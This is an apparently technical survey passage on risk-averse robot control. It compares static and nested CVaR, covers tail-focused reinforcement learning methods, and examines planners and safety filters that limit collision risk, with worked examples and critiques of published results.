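Over long runs, nested CVaR is often far higher than static CVaR. Suppose a robot's cost is the sum of 25 independent Gaussian errors, each with a standard deviation σ of 1. As in the wall example, the CVaR margin at α = 0.05 is 2.063 standard deviations above the mean. Because independent errors partly cancel, the total has a standard deviation of √25 = 5, and the static margin is about 10.3. Nested CVaR adds a margin of 2.063 at every step, as if each error fell in its own worst 5%, for a total margin of about 51.6. That is more than ten standard deviations of the total, so a cost that high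 would practically never occur.

The ratio between the two margins is the square root of the number of steps, so it depends on how finely the engineer divides time:

| The same run, divided into | Static margin | Nested margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps with σ = 1 | 10.3 | 51.6 |
| 100 steps with σ = 0.5 | 10.3 | 103.1 |

The total has the same distribution in both rows, but the nested margin doubles when the controller runs four times as fast. An engineer could compensate by raising α. With 25 steps, α would have to be about 0.76 at each step to match the static margin at α = 0.05, and it would then no longer be the fraction of runs the robot guards against.

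Nested risk can also change what a robot does. In an example by Gagne and Dayan, one action always costs 4. The other usually brings a gain of 2 and leads to a cost of 5 only if four one-in-ten events happen in a row, or about once in 10,000 runs. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR averages the worst tenth of outcomes at each step. At the last step, that tenth is the cost of 5, so the risk is 5. The step before has a one-in-ten chance of leading there, so its risk is also 5, and the same is true of each earlier step. The agent therefore chooses the certain cost of 4. Under static CVaR, the second action has a risk below 0.01, so the agent would choose it instead.

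Gagne and Dayan then compared the three approaches in a simulated grid with a goal on the right, an exit with a small loss on the left and a lava pit below. Moving right doubled the chance of slipping downwards. At α = 0.18, the nested agent left by the exit at once. The fixed agent set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped. The precommitted agent headed for the goal from everywhere, even the row just above the lava. At much higher or lower α, the three behaved more alike. The precommitted result is the least certain, because Gagne and Dayan computed it with a method that other researchers later refuted.

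### The dual decomposition and its refutation

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proposed that method, which adds the current tail level to the state instead of the cost so far. The tail level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than an unbounded cost. A single calculation also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level.

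The method builds on the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary changes the probabilities. If p_s is the probability of moving to state s, the adversary replaces it with a weight ζ_s of at most p_s/α, and

CVaR_α(Z) = maximum over ζ of Σ_s ζ_s · CVaR_{αζ_s/p_s}(Z given s)

where the weights add up to 1. In the example with roads A and B, the adversary gives road A a weight of 1/4 and road B a weight of 3/4. The tail level becomes 1/3 on road A, where the CVaR is 40, and 1 on road B, where it is 20. The weighted average is 25, the correct static CVaR. Hau and colleagues confirm that this formula, due to Pflug and Pichler, is right for a fixed policy.

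The error arises when the robot chooses its actions inside the formula. In one of Hau and colleagues' counterexamples, with returns converted to costs by subtracting each from 100, the robot starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first, it can accept a sure cost of 100 or take a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. In the second, it has no choice and its cost is 90. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is 100 if the robot accepts the sure cost and 114 if it gambles, so the best possible value is 100, but the decomposition gives 96.

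The reason is the order in which the robot and the adversary choose. A real policy is chosen first, and the adversary responds to it. If the robot always accepts the certain cost, the adversary puts all the weight on the first state, and the result is 100. In the decomposition, the robot responds to the adversary instead. If the adversary put all the weight on the first state, the tail level there would be 1, and the robot would switch to the gamble, which has a mean cost of 60. The adversary does best by putting a weight of 0.6 on the first state, where both options then have a CVaR of 100. The result is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. Chow and colleagues assumed that the order makes no difference, a condition known as a saddle point.

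In this example the decomposition only misjudges the value, but it can also select a bad policy. Hau and colleagues built a second process in which the decomposition gives a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.5, measured on returns, where higher is better. The action it selects has a true CVaR of 0, while another action would have achieved 50. A finer grid does not help, the loss can be arbitrarily large, and such failures can occur at any α between 0 and 1. By the time Hau and colleagues reported this, several papers had built on the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

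Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to the tail levels. In the second process, the recursion reaches one state with a level of 0.5 and selects the action for that level. But with this action, the runs through that state make up the entire worst half of all runs, so the correct level there is 1, for which the policy prescribes a different action. No assignment of levels fits both the policy and its true tail. They prove that whenever this happens, the recursion makes the policy look better than it is.

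Godbout and Durand also show that one policy may not be right for all starting risk levels, contrary to earlier hopes. In the same process, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with a current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the current level can therefore be right for at most one of them, whatever algorithm produced it. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

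The CVaR decomposition remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the tail level. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar decomposition finds optimal policies for VaR. In that decomposition the optimiser, rather than an adversary, divides the tail among the next states, so the order of the choices does not matter. Planners that add the cost so far to the state are unaffected by the problem, as are those that use the mean, the exponential criterion or nested risk. For entropic VaR, Hau and colleagues found that a decomposition published in 2022 was wrong even for evaluating a fixed policy. They corrected it for that purpose, but it still fails when used to choose actions.

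### Choosing between static and nested risk

Static CVaR is easier to interpret than nested CVaR. A customer or regulator can understand the statement "the worst 5% of runs are 30 minutes late on average," and an engineer can check it against recorded rollouts. Nested CVaR can't be summarized this way, and Wang and Chapman describe it as difficult to explain intuitively. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend nested risk for sequential decisions, using at each step a measure that satisfies their six axioms. They acknowledge the loss of interpretability and leave open whether it can be avoided.

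Nested risk is most justified when the robot's model may be wrong at every step. In its dual form, an adversary can change the probabilities afresh after each move, whereas in static CVaR a single limit applies to the adversary's changes over the whole run. A robot on unfamiliar ground may well face the same modelling error repeatedly, so a margin that grows with every step is less excessive than it looks in the Gaussian example. Nested risk also suits robots that replan constantly, and one of the off-road planners described later uses it for each candidate path.

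An engineer can use different measures for planning and evaluation. The robot can plan with nested CVaR, which is practical to compute. The engineer then estimates the static CVaR of the finished policy from separate rollouts and adjusts the one-step α until the result is acceptable. This may not find the policy with the lowest static CVaR, but the reported risk is for whole runs.

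## Training policies to avoid rare bad outcomes

Solving static CVaR exactly requires tables that are too large for most robots, so engineers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning. The robot, or a simulation of it, tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters according to the costs that follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the mean cost, which is easier than lowering the CVaR because most rollouts fall outside the tail and provide little information about it.

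### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy gradient method needs a policy that assigns a probability to every action. It runs the policy many times and then changes the policy's parameters θ so that the actions in expensive rollouts become less likely. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) adapted this idea to CVaR. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the policy N times and record the costs Z₁ to Z_N.
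2. Find the empirical VaR, v, which a fraction α of the costs exceed.
3. Discard every rollout that cost v or less.
4. Weight each remaining rollout by its excess cost, Z_i − v, and make its actions less likely in proportion.

In symbols, the estimated gradient is

(1/(αN)) · Σ_i (Z_i − v)⁺ · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(u_t | x_t)

where π_θ(u_t | x_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action u_t in state x_t, and the second sum runs over the steps of rollout i. The optimiser takes a small step in the opposite direction.

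The excess comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, z + E[(Z − z)⁺]/α. For a fixed threshold z, only the expected excess depends on the policy. Changing θ changes how likely each rollout is, so the derivative of the expected excess is the mean of the excess multiplied by the derivative of the rollout's log-probability. That log-probability is a sum over steps, and only the terms for the policy's actions contain θ, so the method works without a model of the environment. The best threshold also changes with θ, but a small change in z has no first-order effect at the minimum.

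*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) used 400 rollouts per update. Only the worst 20 inform the update at α = 0.05, and only the worst four at α = 0.01, which the paper also tested. An average over 20 rollouts has a standard error about 4.5 times as large as one over 400, and collecting 400 tail rollouts at α = 0.05 would take 8,000 in total. Weighting each rollout by how far it exceeds v makes the estimate even noisier. If v is 30 minutes, a delivery 70 minutes late counts as much as forty deliveries 31 minutes late.

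### When all the worst runs cost the same

More data does not help if the worst rollouts all have the same cost. Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated maze in which each step costs 1, up to a total of 32, and reaching the target earns a credit of 16. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard adds an exponentially distributed cost with a mean of 32. The guard raises the route's mean cost by only 6.4 but its CVaR at α = 0.05 by about 76, so the long route, which avoids the guard, has the lower CVaR.

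Policies trained with the standard CVaR gradient never learned the long route. At one stage, as many as 90% of rollouts reached neither the target nor the guard, each with a cost of 32. The empirical VaR was then usually also 32, so every excess over it was zero, and so was the gradient. For the same reason, a robot that fails 6% of the time and one that fails 60% of the time look equally risky at α = 0.05. In some batches, up to half the rollouts took the long route, but the algorithm discarded them all because they had low costs. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

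They also prove that training is unlikely to escape by chance. If a fraction β > α of rollouts share the highest cost, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most n·exp(−2N(β − α)²). With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and batches of N = 400 rollouts, this is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make the bound smaller, because escape requires a batch that happens to contain very few of the worst rollouts.

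### Getting more from each batch

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in training, which produces more tail rollouts, and then weights the rollouts to correct for the change. If a simulator makes emergency braking ten times as likely, each rollout with emergency braking gets a tenth of its usual weight. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling only from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its former value, enough to make up for the discarded rollouts. Their algorithm, CeSoR, approaches this by adjusting the conditions after every batch to resemble those of the worst rollouts. It needs control over the conditions, which *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes as unrealistic for many problems.

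CeSoR also starts risk-neutral, with α at 1, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. Successful runs therefore count at the start, when the policy has most to learn from them. In the maze, neither importance sampling nor the gradual schedule was enough alone. The policy remained stuck with only importance sampling and learned the short route with only the schedule. It learned the long route when training used both.

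In a second test, a simulated car followed an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver braked hard in about 4% of runs. At α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR was 28% lower than the baselines'. Training with the standard CVaR gradient gave a worse CVaR than training on the mean, so targeting the tail can increase tail risk if the algorithm learns badly.

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep all the rollouts and cap the good returns. In terms of the cost Z, they raise every value below a threshold c to c and minimise the mean of max(Z, c). Since max(Z, c) = c + (Z − c)⁺, for a fixed c this is equivalent to minimising the mean excess over c, as the exact method for static CVaR does. They prove that if c is the VaR of the best policy, a policy that minimises the capped mean also minimises the CVaR. Low-cost rollouts still provide information because the algorithm compares each rollout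 with a learned average. A rollout at the cap is better than average, so its actions become more likely.

The VaR of the best policy is unknown, so the algorithm follows the VaR of the current policy but never lets c rise above a preset level. Setting that level slightly below the cost of doing nothing helps to prevent a zero gradient. Mead and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of the maze, without the limit of 32 on step costs. They compared it with the standard CVaR gradient and with a version based on PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the policy. Each method had six training runs:

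| Method (α = 0.05) | Learned the long route | Learned the short route | Did not reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a grid version of the maze, CVaR with PPO always succeeded, but capping needed only about half as many steps. On a simulated road network, the two methods were about equally fast, although two of the eight PPO runs failed and Mead and colleagues excluded those runs from the main comparison.

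The preset level for c is a weakness of the method. In both mazes, the theoretically correct value led to the short route, and a looser one worked better. In a simulated lunar landing, the method needed a value taken from a fully trained risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

### Critics that predict a distribution

These methods use each batch for one round of updates and then collect a new one, which is slow on a real robot. Actor-critic methods can reuse old data by storing individual steps and using them to train a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining cost from a state and an action. The policy, or actor, then shifts towards actions with lower predicted cost. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean of this cost, while a distributional critic predicts the whole distribution, usually as a histogram or a list of quantiles.

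Suppose a step with cost c takes the robot from state x to state x′. Training moves the predicted distribution at x towards c plus γ times the predicted distribution at x′, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. The loss function for each quantile penalises predictions that are too low and too high at different rates. For the 90% quantile, it penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles where 10% of outcomes lie above it. With ten equally spaced quantiles, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the two highest.

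Choosing the action with the lowest predicted CVaR in every state does not minimise the CVaR of the whole run, because the critic predicts only what is still to come. At the junction, a late delivery robot following even a perfect critic would take the main road, although the shortcut is better for the run as a whole.

This rule also does not minimise nested CVaR, because nested CVaR requires each state to pass back a single risk value and the critic passes back a whole distribution. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that such methods learn a policy that is optimal for neither objective. Lim and Malik proposed a modification that targets static CVaR, but Mead and colleagues cite later tests in which it performed poorly compared with policy gradients. Most policy gradient methods also do not reach the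 static optimum, because they search only among policies that ignore the cost so far. Mead and colleagues avoid this by adding the running total to the state.

### Randomness, ignorance and RACER

A single distributional critic represents aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in its training data. Its predictions may be wrong yet show little uncertainty at speeds the robot has never tried. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) also represents epistemic uncertainty by training several critics separately and pooling their predictions, which should differ more where there is less data.

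CVaR responds strongly to such disagreement. Suppose four of five critics predict no cost and the fifth predicts a 50% chance of a crash that costs 10. At α = 0.1, the average of their separate CVaRs is 2. Pooling their predictions gives a 10% chance of a crash, which makes up the entire tail, so the CVaR is 10. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never lower than the average of the separate CVaRs. In their example of a simulated rollover that only one critic predicted, the pooled mean hardly changed but the CVaR worsened sharply. However, disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make.

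RACER, Stachowicz and Levine's method for high-speed off-road driving, also limits the car's speed at first and raises the limit only when the predicted CVaR supports it. Training deliberately makes the critics less certain about speeds beyond the limit, which are unfamiliar. The policy ignores the cost accumulated so far, though they acknowledge that an optimal policy would account for it.

RACER trained a one-tenth-scale car on an outdoor figure-eight course, with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard risk-neutral method, as the baseline. RACER had two failures during training and SAC had four. Two of SAC's failures occurred above 2 m/s, and none of RACER's did. RACER's final speed was 3.32 m/s, compared with 2.92 m/s for SAC. These counts are too small to establish a difference in crash rate. If both methods were equally prone to failure, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures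 about a third of the time.

The simulations provide stronger evidence. Each method had five training runs of 250,000 steps, on flat and on bumpy ground:

| Method | Rollovers, flat | Final speed, flat (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| Safety critic (rejects actions likely to fail) | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| CVaR with a Gaussian critic | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
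| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

On flat ground, accounting for ignorance reduced rollovers from 122 to 69. But even without it, RACER had fewer than half as many rollovers as SAC, so accounting for ignorance explains only part of the improvement over SAC. Speed fell sharply when RACER was most cautious, at tail levels of 0.05 and below. On bumpy ground, RACER still rolled over about once every 2,500 steps. Stachowicz and Levine say they do not aim to provide a true safety constraint, which a full-scale car would need.

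### One policy with adjustable caution

RACER fixes α before training, whereas the policy in NAVER LABS's *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021) takes the level of caution as an input, so a user can make the same robot careful around small children and fast in a warehouse without people. During training, both the policy and its distributional critic receive this setting along with the sensor readings. The paper tests CVaR and one other family of coherent risk measures, and in both, a lower setting means more caution.

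In one study, wheeled robots trained for 5,000 episodes in 500 random simulated environments and were tested in 50 new ones. The adjustable policy collided less often at a setting of 0.25 than at higher settings, but it earned a lower return. SAC collided more often than the distributional methods. A separate policy trained only for a setting of 0.25 was overcautious, and on the real robot it wavered from side to side near obstacles. On a 107.4 m course through a cluttered office, SAC had five collisions and the other policies had at most one each.

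All the policies still averaged more than 0.15 collisions per simulated episode, which NAVER LABS called disappointing and blamed partly on sparse, low-cost sensors. Every collision also carried the same penalty, so the critic could not learn to distinguish a light touch from a hard impact. NAVER LABS compared the policies by collisions and mean return, and left comparing them by the risk measures they were trained on to future work. The experiment is therefore evidence that the setting changes the robot's behaviour, but it does not measure how close any policy came to the lowest possible CVaR.

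### CVaR as a constraint

A policy that minimises only CVaR has no reason to improve runs outside the tail. An alternative is to minimise the mean cost while keeping the CVaR below a limit b. The usual method adds a penalty to the objective:

E[Z] + λ · (CVaR(Z) − b)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. After each batch, the algorithm raises λ if the estimated CVaR is above b and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero, so an engineer does not have to adjust the penalty by hand. The limit can also apply to a different quantity from the one the robot minimises. For example, the robot can minimise travel time subject to a limit on time near obstacles.

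When they are the same, each rollout has a weight in the policy gradient of

Z + (λ/α) · (Z − z)⁺

All rollouts contribute through the first term, and those in the tail count more. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, each minute beyond the threshold z counts eleven times as much as a minute below it, so a few extreme rollouts can still dominate an update. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) proved that an algorithm for CVaR-constrained problems converges to a local optimum, which may be worse than the best policy.

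### A walking robot that chooses its own risk level

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used such a constraint to train a four-legged robot, and limited the influence of extreme runs the way PPO limits its updates. Their limit b followed a moving average of the policy's own VaR rather than a fixed safety requirement. Since CVaR is never below VaR, the penalty kept pushing the tail down throughout training. The trained policies therefore do not satisfy any limit chosen in advance.

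They trained policies at five tail levels from 0.05 to 0.75, and one with ordinary PPO, all on flat simulated ground. They then tested them under eight changed conditions:

| Condition | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting velocity readings, delayed commands, rough ground, pushes | Small α |
| Changed friction, outdated sensor readings | α = 0.25 |
| Changed motor gains, 20-degree slope | PPO |

The policy with α = 0.05 achieved nearly twice the mean and tail performance of PPO, both with drifting readings and with delayed commands. Zeng and Dixit consider this consistent with known robustness guarantees for small α. But the dual form of CVaR only covers changes in the probabilities of outcomes that could occur in training. The training did not include delayed commands, so the theory does not fully explain the measured improvement.

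No single α was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit used a bandit algorithm to choose among policies. Such an algorithm tries several options and gradually favours the one with the highest return. It scores each policy by its average return so far plus a margin that shrinks as the policy gets more trials, and runs the policy with the highest score. In tests with three policies on a Unitree Go2 robot, it settled on PPO for flat ground and α = 0.25 for a ramp, each within about two minutes.

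On artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath, the bandit dropped the policy that fell least:

| Policy | Success on the ramp | Success on grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.09 |

The bandit maximises average reward, so it rejected the most cautious policy for being slow and split its choices between the other two. This defeats the purpose of the risk-averse training where it mattered most. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge this limitation and leave using a risk measure for selection to future work. The success rates are also uncertain. The paper reports 15 trials for each policy and setting, but a 70% success rate would mean 10.5 successes, so the percentages and the number of trials cannot both be right.

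### Checking a policy's actions after training

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, combined a CVaR constraint with a check of the trained policy. Their method, VIA, assigns a cost of 1 to every step a wheeled robot spends within 0.5 m of an obstacle. A distance of 0.4 m counts as a collision and ends the episode. A distributional critic predicts the quantiles of this cost. The policy also receives the remaining cost budget, which starts at the estimated VaR and falls as the robot incurs costs, so it can take past costs into account.

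After every 70 episodes, VIA raises its VaR estimate if more than 10% of them had costs at or above it, and lowers the estimate if fewer did. To update λ, it compares the limit with the mean cost plus the VaR instead of estimating the CVaR directly. This sum can be much lower than the CVaR. For the delivery robot with ten possible delays, the sum is 12.1 minutes at α = 0.2, while the CVaR is 25. A robot could therefore pass VIA's test and still exceed the limit on its CVaR.

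He and colleagues compared VIA with several baselines in a simulated arena with eight obstacles, using the same underlying algorithm, TD3, for all of them:

| Method | What it limits | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Mean cost | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| RCPO | Mean cost | 90.0% | 4.0% |
| WCSAC | CVaR, assuming Gaussian costs | 88.0% | 12.0% |
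| CVaR-CPO | CVaR, from quantiles | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| VIA | CVaR, from quantiles | 98.3% | 1.7% |

VIA did best, but the other two CVaR methods had more collisions than RCPO, which limits only the mean. The details of the algorithm evidently mattered at least as much as the choice of risk measure. The move to TD3 may also have hurt CVaR-CPO, since its original version learns only from fresh rollouts. Within VIA, collisions fell from 12% at a tail level of 0.9 to 1.7% at the more cautious level of 0.1.

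After training, a reachability tool called POLAR computes guaranteed bounds on the forward and turning speeds the policy could choose in a given state if every sensor input were wrong by up to 0.01. It does this by propagating the whole range of inputs through the network. He et al. then simulate nine combinations of speeds from within these bounds, each for one control interval. A state passes if none of the nine leads to a collision, and the "safety rate" is the share of states that pass. They point out that the formal guarantee covers only the bounds on the actions, not the robot's subsequent motion. The check takes about 2.5 seconds per state and requires a small network, with a hidden dimension of 26.

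The real-world results show that the safety rate can be a poor guide to collisions. In 500 trials with a Clearpath Jackal robot, the collision rate was 8.0%, almost five times the simulated rate, and success fell to 90.0%, yet the safety rate was 99.2%, compared with 99.1% in simulation. A typical run has about 90 states, so a single dangerous one lowers its safety rate by only about one percentage point. In real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states still passed the safety check. The check also considers only small sensor errors over one control interval, whereas He and colleagues attribute the drop in success to difficulties of physical deployment, including actuation delays.

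### Why a low CVaR in training is not a bound

All these methods take a tail level α, but none provides an error probability δ. During training, the algorithm has only an estimate of the CVaR, often from a few rollouts. A Lagrange multiplier pushes this estimate towards the limit, so the true CVaR can be above or below the limit. Convergence proofs don't provide δ either, because they show that the parameters approach a local optimum but not how high the CVaR is there.

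Choosing the policy version with the best estimated CVaR makes that estimate too optimistic. Greenberg and colleagues tested their maze policy every ten updates over 250 updates and kept the version with the best CVaR. Suppose 25 such versions all had a true CVaR of 30 minutes, and the estimates had independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The lowest of the 25 estimates would be about 24 minutes on average. Greenberg and colleagues therefore report results from separate test episodes.

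The ± figures in these papers are not confidence bounds either. In VIA's simulated success rate of 98.3 ± 4.9%, the ± 4.9 is the spread between training runs with different random seeds, and the upper end of the range exceeds 100%. To get a bound, an engineer has to stop changing the policy and run new, independent rollouts in the conditions of interest. The 500 real trials by He and colleagues, with about 40 collisions, are closer to this than any of the training results. If those trials were independent, they would support a bound on the collision rate in that laboratory.

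## Risk limits in planners and safety filters

Besides being trained to act cautiously, a robot can limit its risk while it runs by predicting what its next actions might lead to and ruling out those that are too dangerous. Many planners do this with model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, executes the first and plans again. A safety filter checks the actions proposed by another controller, often a neural network, and changes them only when they break a risk limit.

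### Spreading a risk limit over many steps

A chance constraint can apply to a single time step or to a whole run. If a robot has a 5% chance of a collision at each of 50 steps, and the steps are independent, it has a 92% chance of at least one collision during the run. Yet almost all the MPC planners that Akella and colleagues survey limit risk separately at each step.

The union bound is the simplest way to limit risk over a whole run. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a planner can keep the total within 5% over 50 steps by allowing 0.1% per step. For Gaussian position errors, this raises the margin from 1.645σ to 3.09σ, or from 16 cm to 31 cm if σ is 10 cm.

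The union bound holds however the errors at different steps are related, which can make it wasteful:

| Errors at the 50 steps | Limit per step for 5% overall | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Relation unknown (union bound) | 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| Independent | 0.103% | 3.08σ |
| Identical | 5% | 1.645σ |

Real robots usually fall between the last two rows. A robot that is 10 cm off course now will still be about 10 cm off course a tenth of a second later, and the union bound counts the same danger twice. As with nested CVaR, shorter steps widen the margin. With 500 steps instead of 50, the limit per step falls to 0.01% and the margin rises to 3.72σ, although the robot is in hardly any more danger.

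The limits only have to add up to 5%, so a planner can allow more risk in a narrow doorway and less in the open. One method in Akella and colleagues' survey avoids dividing the limit. It takes the largest cost along each predicted run and limits the CVaR of those costs, so each run counts only once.

Limiting the risk of each plan does not limit the risk of the whole mission. An MPC planner executes only the first step of a 50-step plan, then makes a new plan with a new 5% risk limit. If each executed step carries an independent 0.1% risk of collision, a mission of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of a collision.

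### Scoring actions on sampled futures

When the robot's model is linear and the disturbances are Gaussian, the predicted positions are Gaussian too. The planner then only has to keep the average path the required number of standard deviations from each wall. Akella and colleagues show that this is a quadratic program. But a pedestrian at a kerb may wait or cross, and a single Gaussian describes neither outcome well. CVaR suits such cases because a planner can estimate it from samples of any distribution.

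*Wasserstein distributionally robust risk-constrained iterative MPC for motion planning* (2023) constrains the CVaR of a loss to be at most zero. The loss is the required distance to an obstacle minus the actual distance, so the robot must keep at least the required distance on average over the worst fraction α of obstacle positions.

*RCSP* uses CVaR as part of a score. For each decision, it carries out these steps:

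1. Weight several simple models of obstacle motion, such as standing still, yielding or moving aggressively, by how well they predicted recent observations.
2. Sample a number of possible futures from the weighted models.
3. Simulate every candidate velocity command in every future, recording the robot's progress and its risk at the most dangerous moment.
4. Score each command by its average progress minus a fixed weight times the CVaR of its risk.
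5. Pass the best command through a separate safety check, which looks for enough clearance over a short simulated motion.

Other MPC planners can score whole sequences of actions in the same way. The following example shows how the choice of risk measure affects the decision. A robot compares three commands on 100 sampled futures, and all three make the same progress:

| Command | Risk cost in the 100 futures | Mean | CVaR (α = 0.05) | Worst future |
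|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the doorway now | 0 in 95, 10 in 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Go around | 1 in 99, 12 in 1 | 1.11 | 3.2 | 12 |
| Wait | 4 in all | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean favours the doorway, CVaR favours going around, and the single worst future favours waiting. *RCSP* argues for CVaR on these grounds, noting that one extreme or noisy sample can dominate a worst-case score and make the robot brake or take long detours. But the paper did not test worst-case scoring, and its comparison with the mean is inconclusive. It ran each method 60 times in simulated bottlenecks with moving obstacles:

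| Method | Success | Collisions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full *RCSP* | 100% | 0% | 536 ms |
| Fixed weights for the motion models | 100% | 0% | 429 ms |
| Mean instead of CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 428 ms |
| CVaR without the safety check | 18.3% | 46.7% | 408 ms |

Using the mean led to one collision in 60 runs, while removing the safety check, which uses no risk measure, led to 28. In another simulated task, where the robot could observe everything it needed, a safety check alone and one combined with CVaR scoring each had one collision in 20 episodes. The time per decision is also a problem, since a robot moving at 1 m/s travels about half a metre in the 536 ms each decision takes.

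On DynaBARN, a public benchmark with a simulated Jackal robot, the established local planners DWA and TEB had official success rates of 96.7% and 93.3%, compared with 80% for *RCSP*. But the ranking depends on how one defines success. *RCSP* finished within 0.45 m of the goal in every run, while the other two did so in fewer than a third.

### Five samples in the tail

With 100 futures and α = 0.05, the CVaR depends on just five samples. In the example above, suppose the future in which going around has a cost of 12 has a true probability of 1%. That future is missing from 37% of sets of 100 futures, and the estimated CVaR of the command is then 1. In another 26% it appears at least twice, which raises the estimate to 5.4 or more and makes waiting look better. A robot that draws new samples for every plan may therefore keep switching between going around and waiting.

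*RCSP* gives a bound on this error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated CVaR of every candidate command is within

(B/α) · √( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) )

of its true value under the model, where B is the largest possible risk cost, M the number of commands and N the number of futures. With 20 commands, 100 futures, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.7B. The bound is useless here, because no error can exceed B. Reducing it to 0.1B would take about 134,000 futures, and halving α would quadruple that number. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound, but a planner that samples a few hundred futures several times a second has no useful guarantee about its tail estimates.

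### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

A safety filter can use a barrier function, h, instead of simulating far into the future. The function is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. Without randomness, the filter requires h(x′) ≥ r·h(x), where x is the current state, x′ is the next one and r is a constant between 0 and 1. With r = 0.8, a robot 50 cm from the wall may move at most 10 cm closer in one step, and a robot 10 cm away may move at most 2 cm closer. If the condition holds at every step, a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

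When the next state is random, Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, apply the condition to a tail average. Because high values of h are good, the relevant tail is on the left: the average of the lowest fraction α of possible values of h(x′) must be at least r·h(x). With −h as the cost, the condition is

CVaR(−h(x′)) ≤ −r·h(x)

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action u that is closest to the proposed action u₀, minimising ‖u − u₀‖², while meeting this condition and the robot's physical limits. If u₀ already meets both, the filter leaves it unchanged.

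Suppose each movement has a Gaussian error with σ = 5 cm, and α = 0.1. The worst tenth of movements then end an average of 8.8 cm closer to the wall than intended. From 50 cm away, the robot may move forward only 1.2 cm instead of 10 cm. From 20 cm away, it has to retreat. If the other controller keeps driving it forward, the robot hovers about 44 cm from the wall. With α = 1, which uses the mean, it would hover around the wall and be on the wrong side of it half the time.

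Ahmadi and colleagues observed a similar difference in a detailed simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. The filter predicted each walking step with a simplified linear model. They bounded the model's errors using several hours of simulated walking, then drew random samples within those bounds and treated them as equally likely. The original controller walked the robot into a wall. With the filter at α = 0.999, which is close to using the mean, the robot stopped at the wall but still crossed the safety limit, and at α = 0.1 it kept clear. In another test, with an angled wall and α = 0.5, the robot stepped sideways and continued forward. These are single demonstrations, so they do not show how often the filter fails.

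The paper contains an error that matters for implementation. It defines CVaR as the average of the lowest values of h, but its formula is Rockafellar and Uryasev's for costs, which averages the highest values and therefore the safest outcomes. The reported behaviour matches the definition rather than the formula. Applying the formula to −h corrects the error. It also simplifies the computation, because the condition becomes convex for a linear model and a linear barrier function, whereas the published version needs a method for non-convex problems.

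The guarantee is also narrower than "CVaR-safe" may suggest. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a nested CVaR of h stays non-negative at every future time. For a robot in a safe state, the condition implies that the next state is unsafe with probability at most α. At α = 0.1, this bound alone would allow failure in almost every 50-step run. The hovering robot is much safer because r keeps it well away from the wall, but a designer has to work out this extra safety for each system.

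### Distributionally robust CVaR

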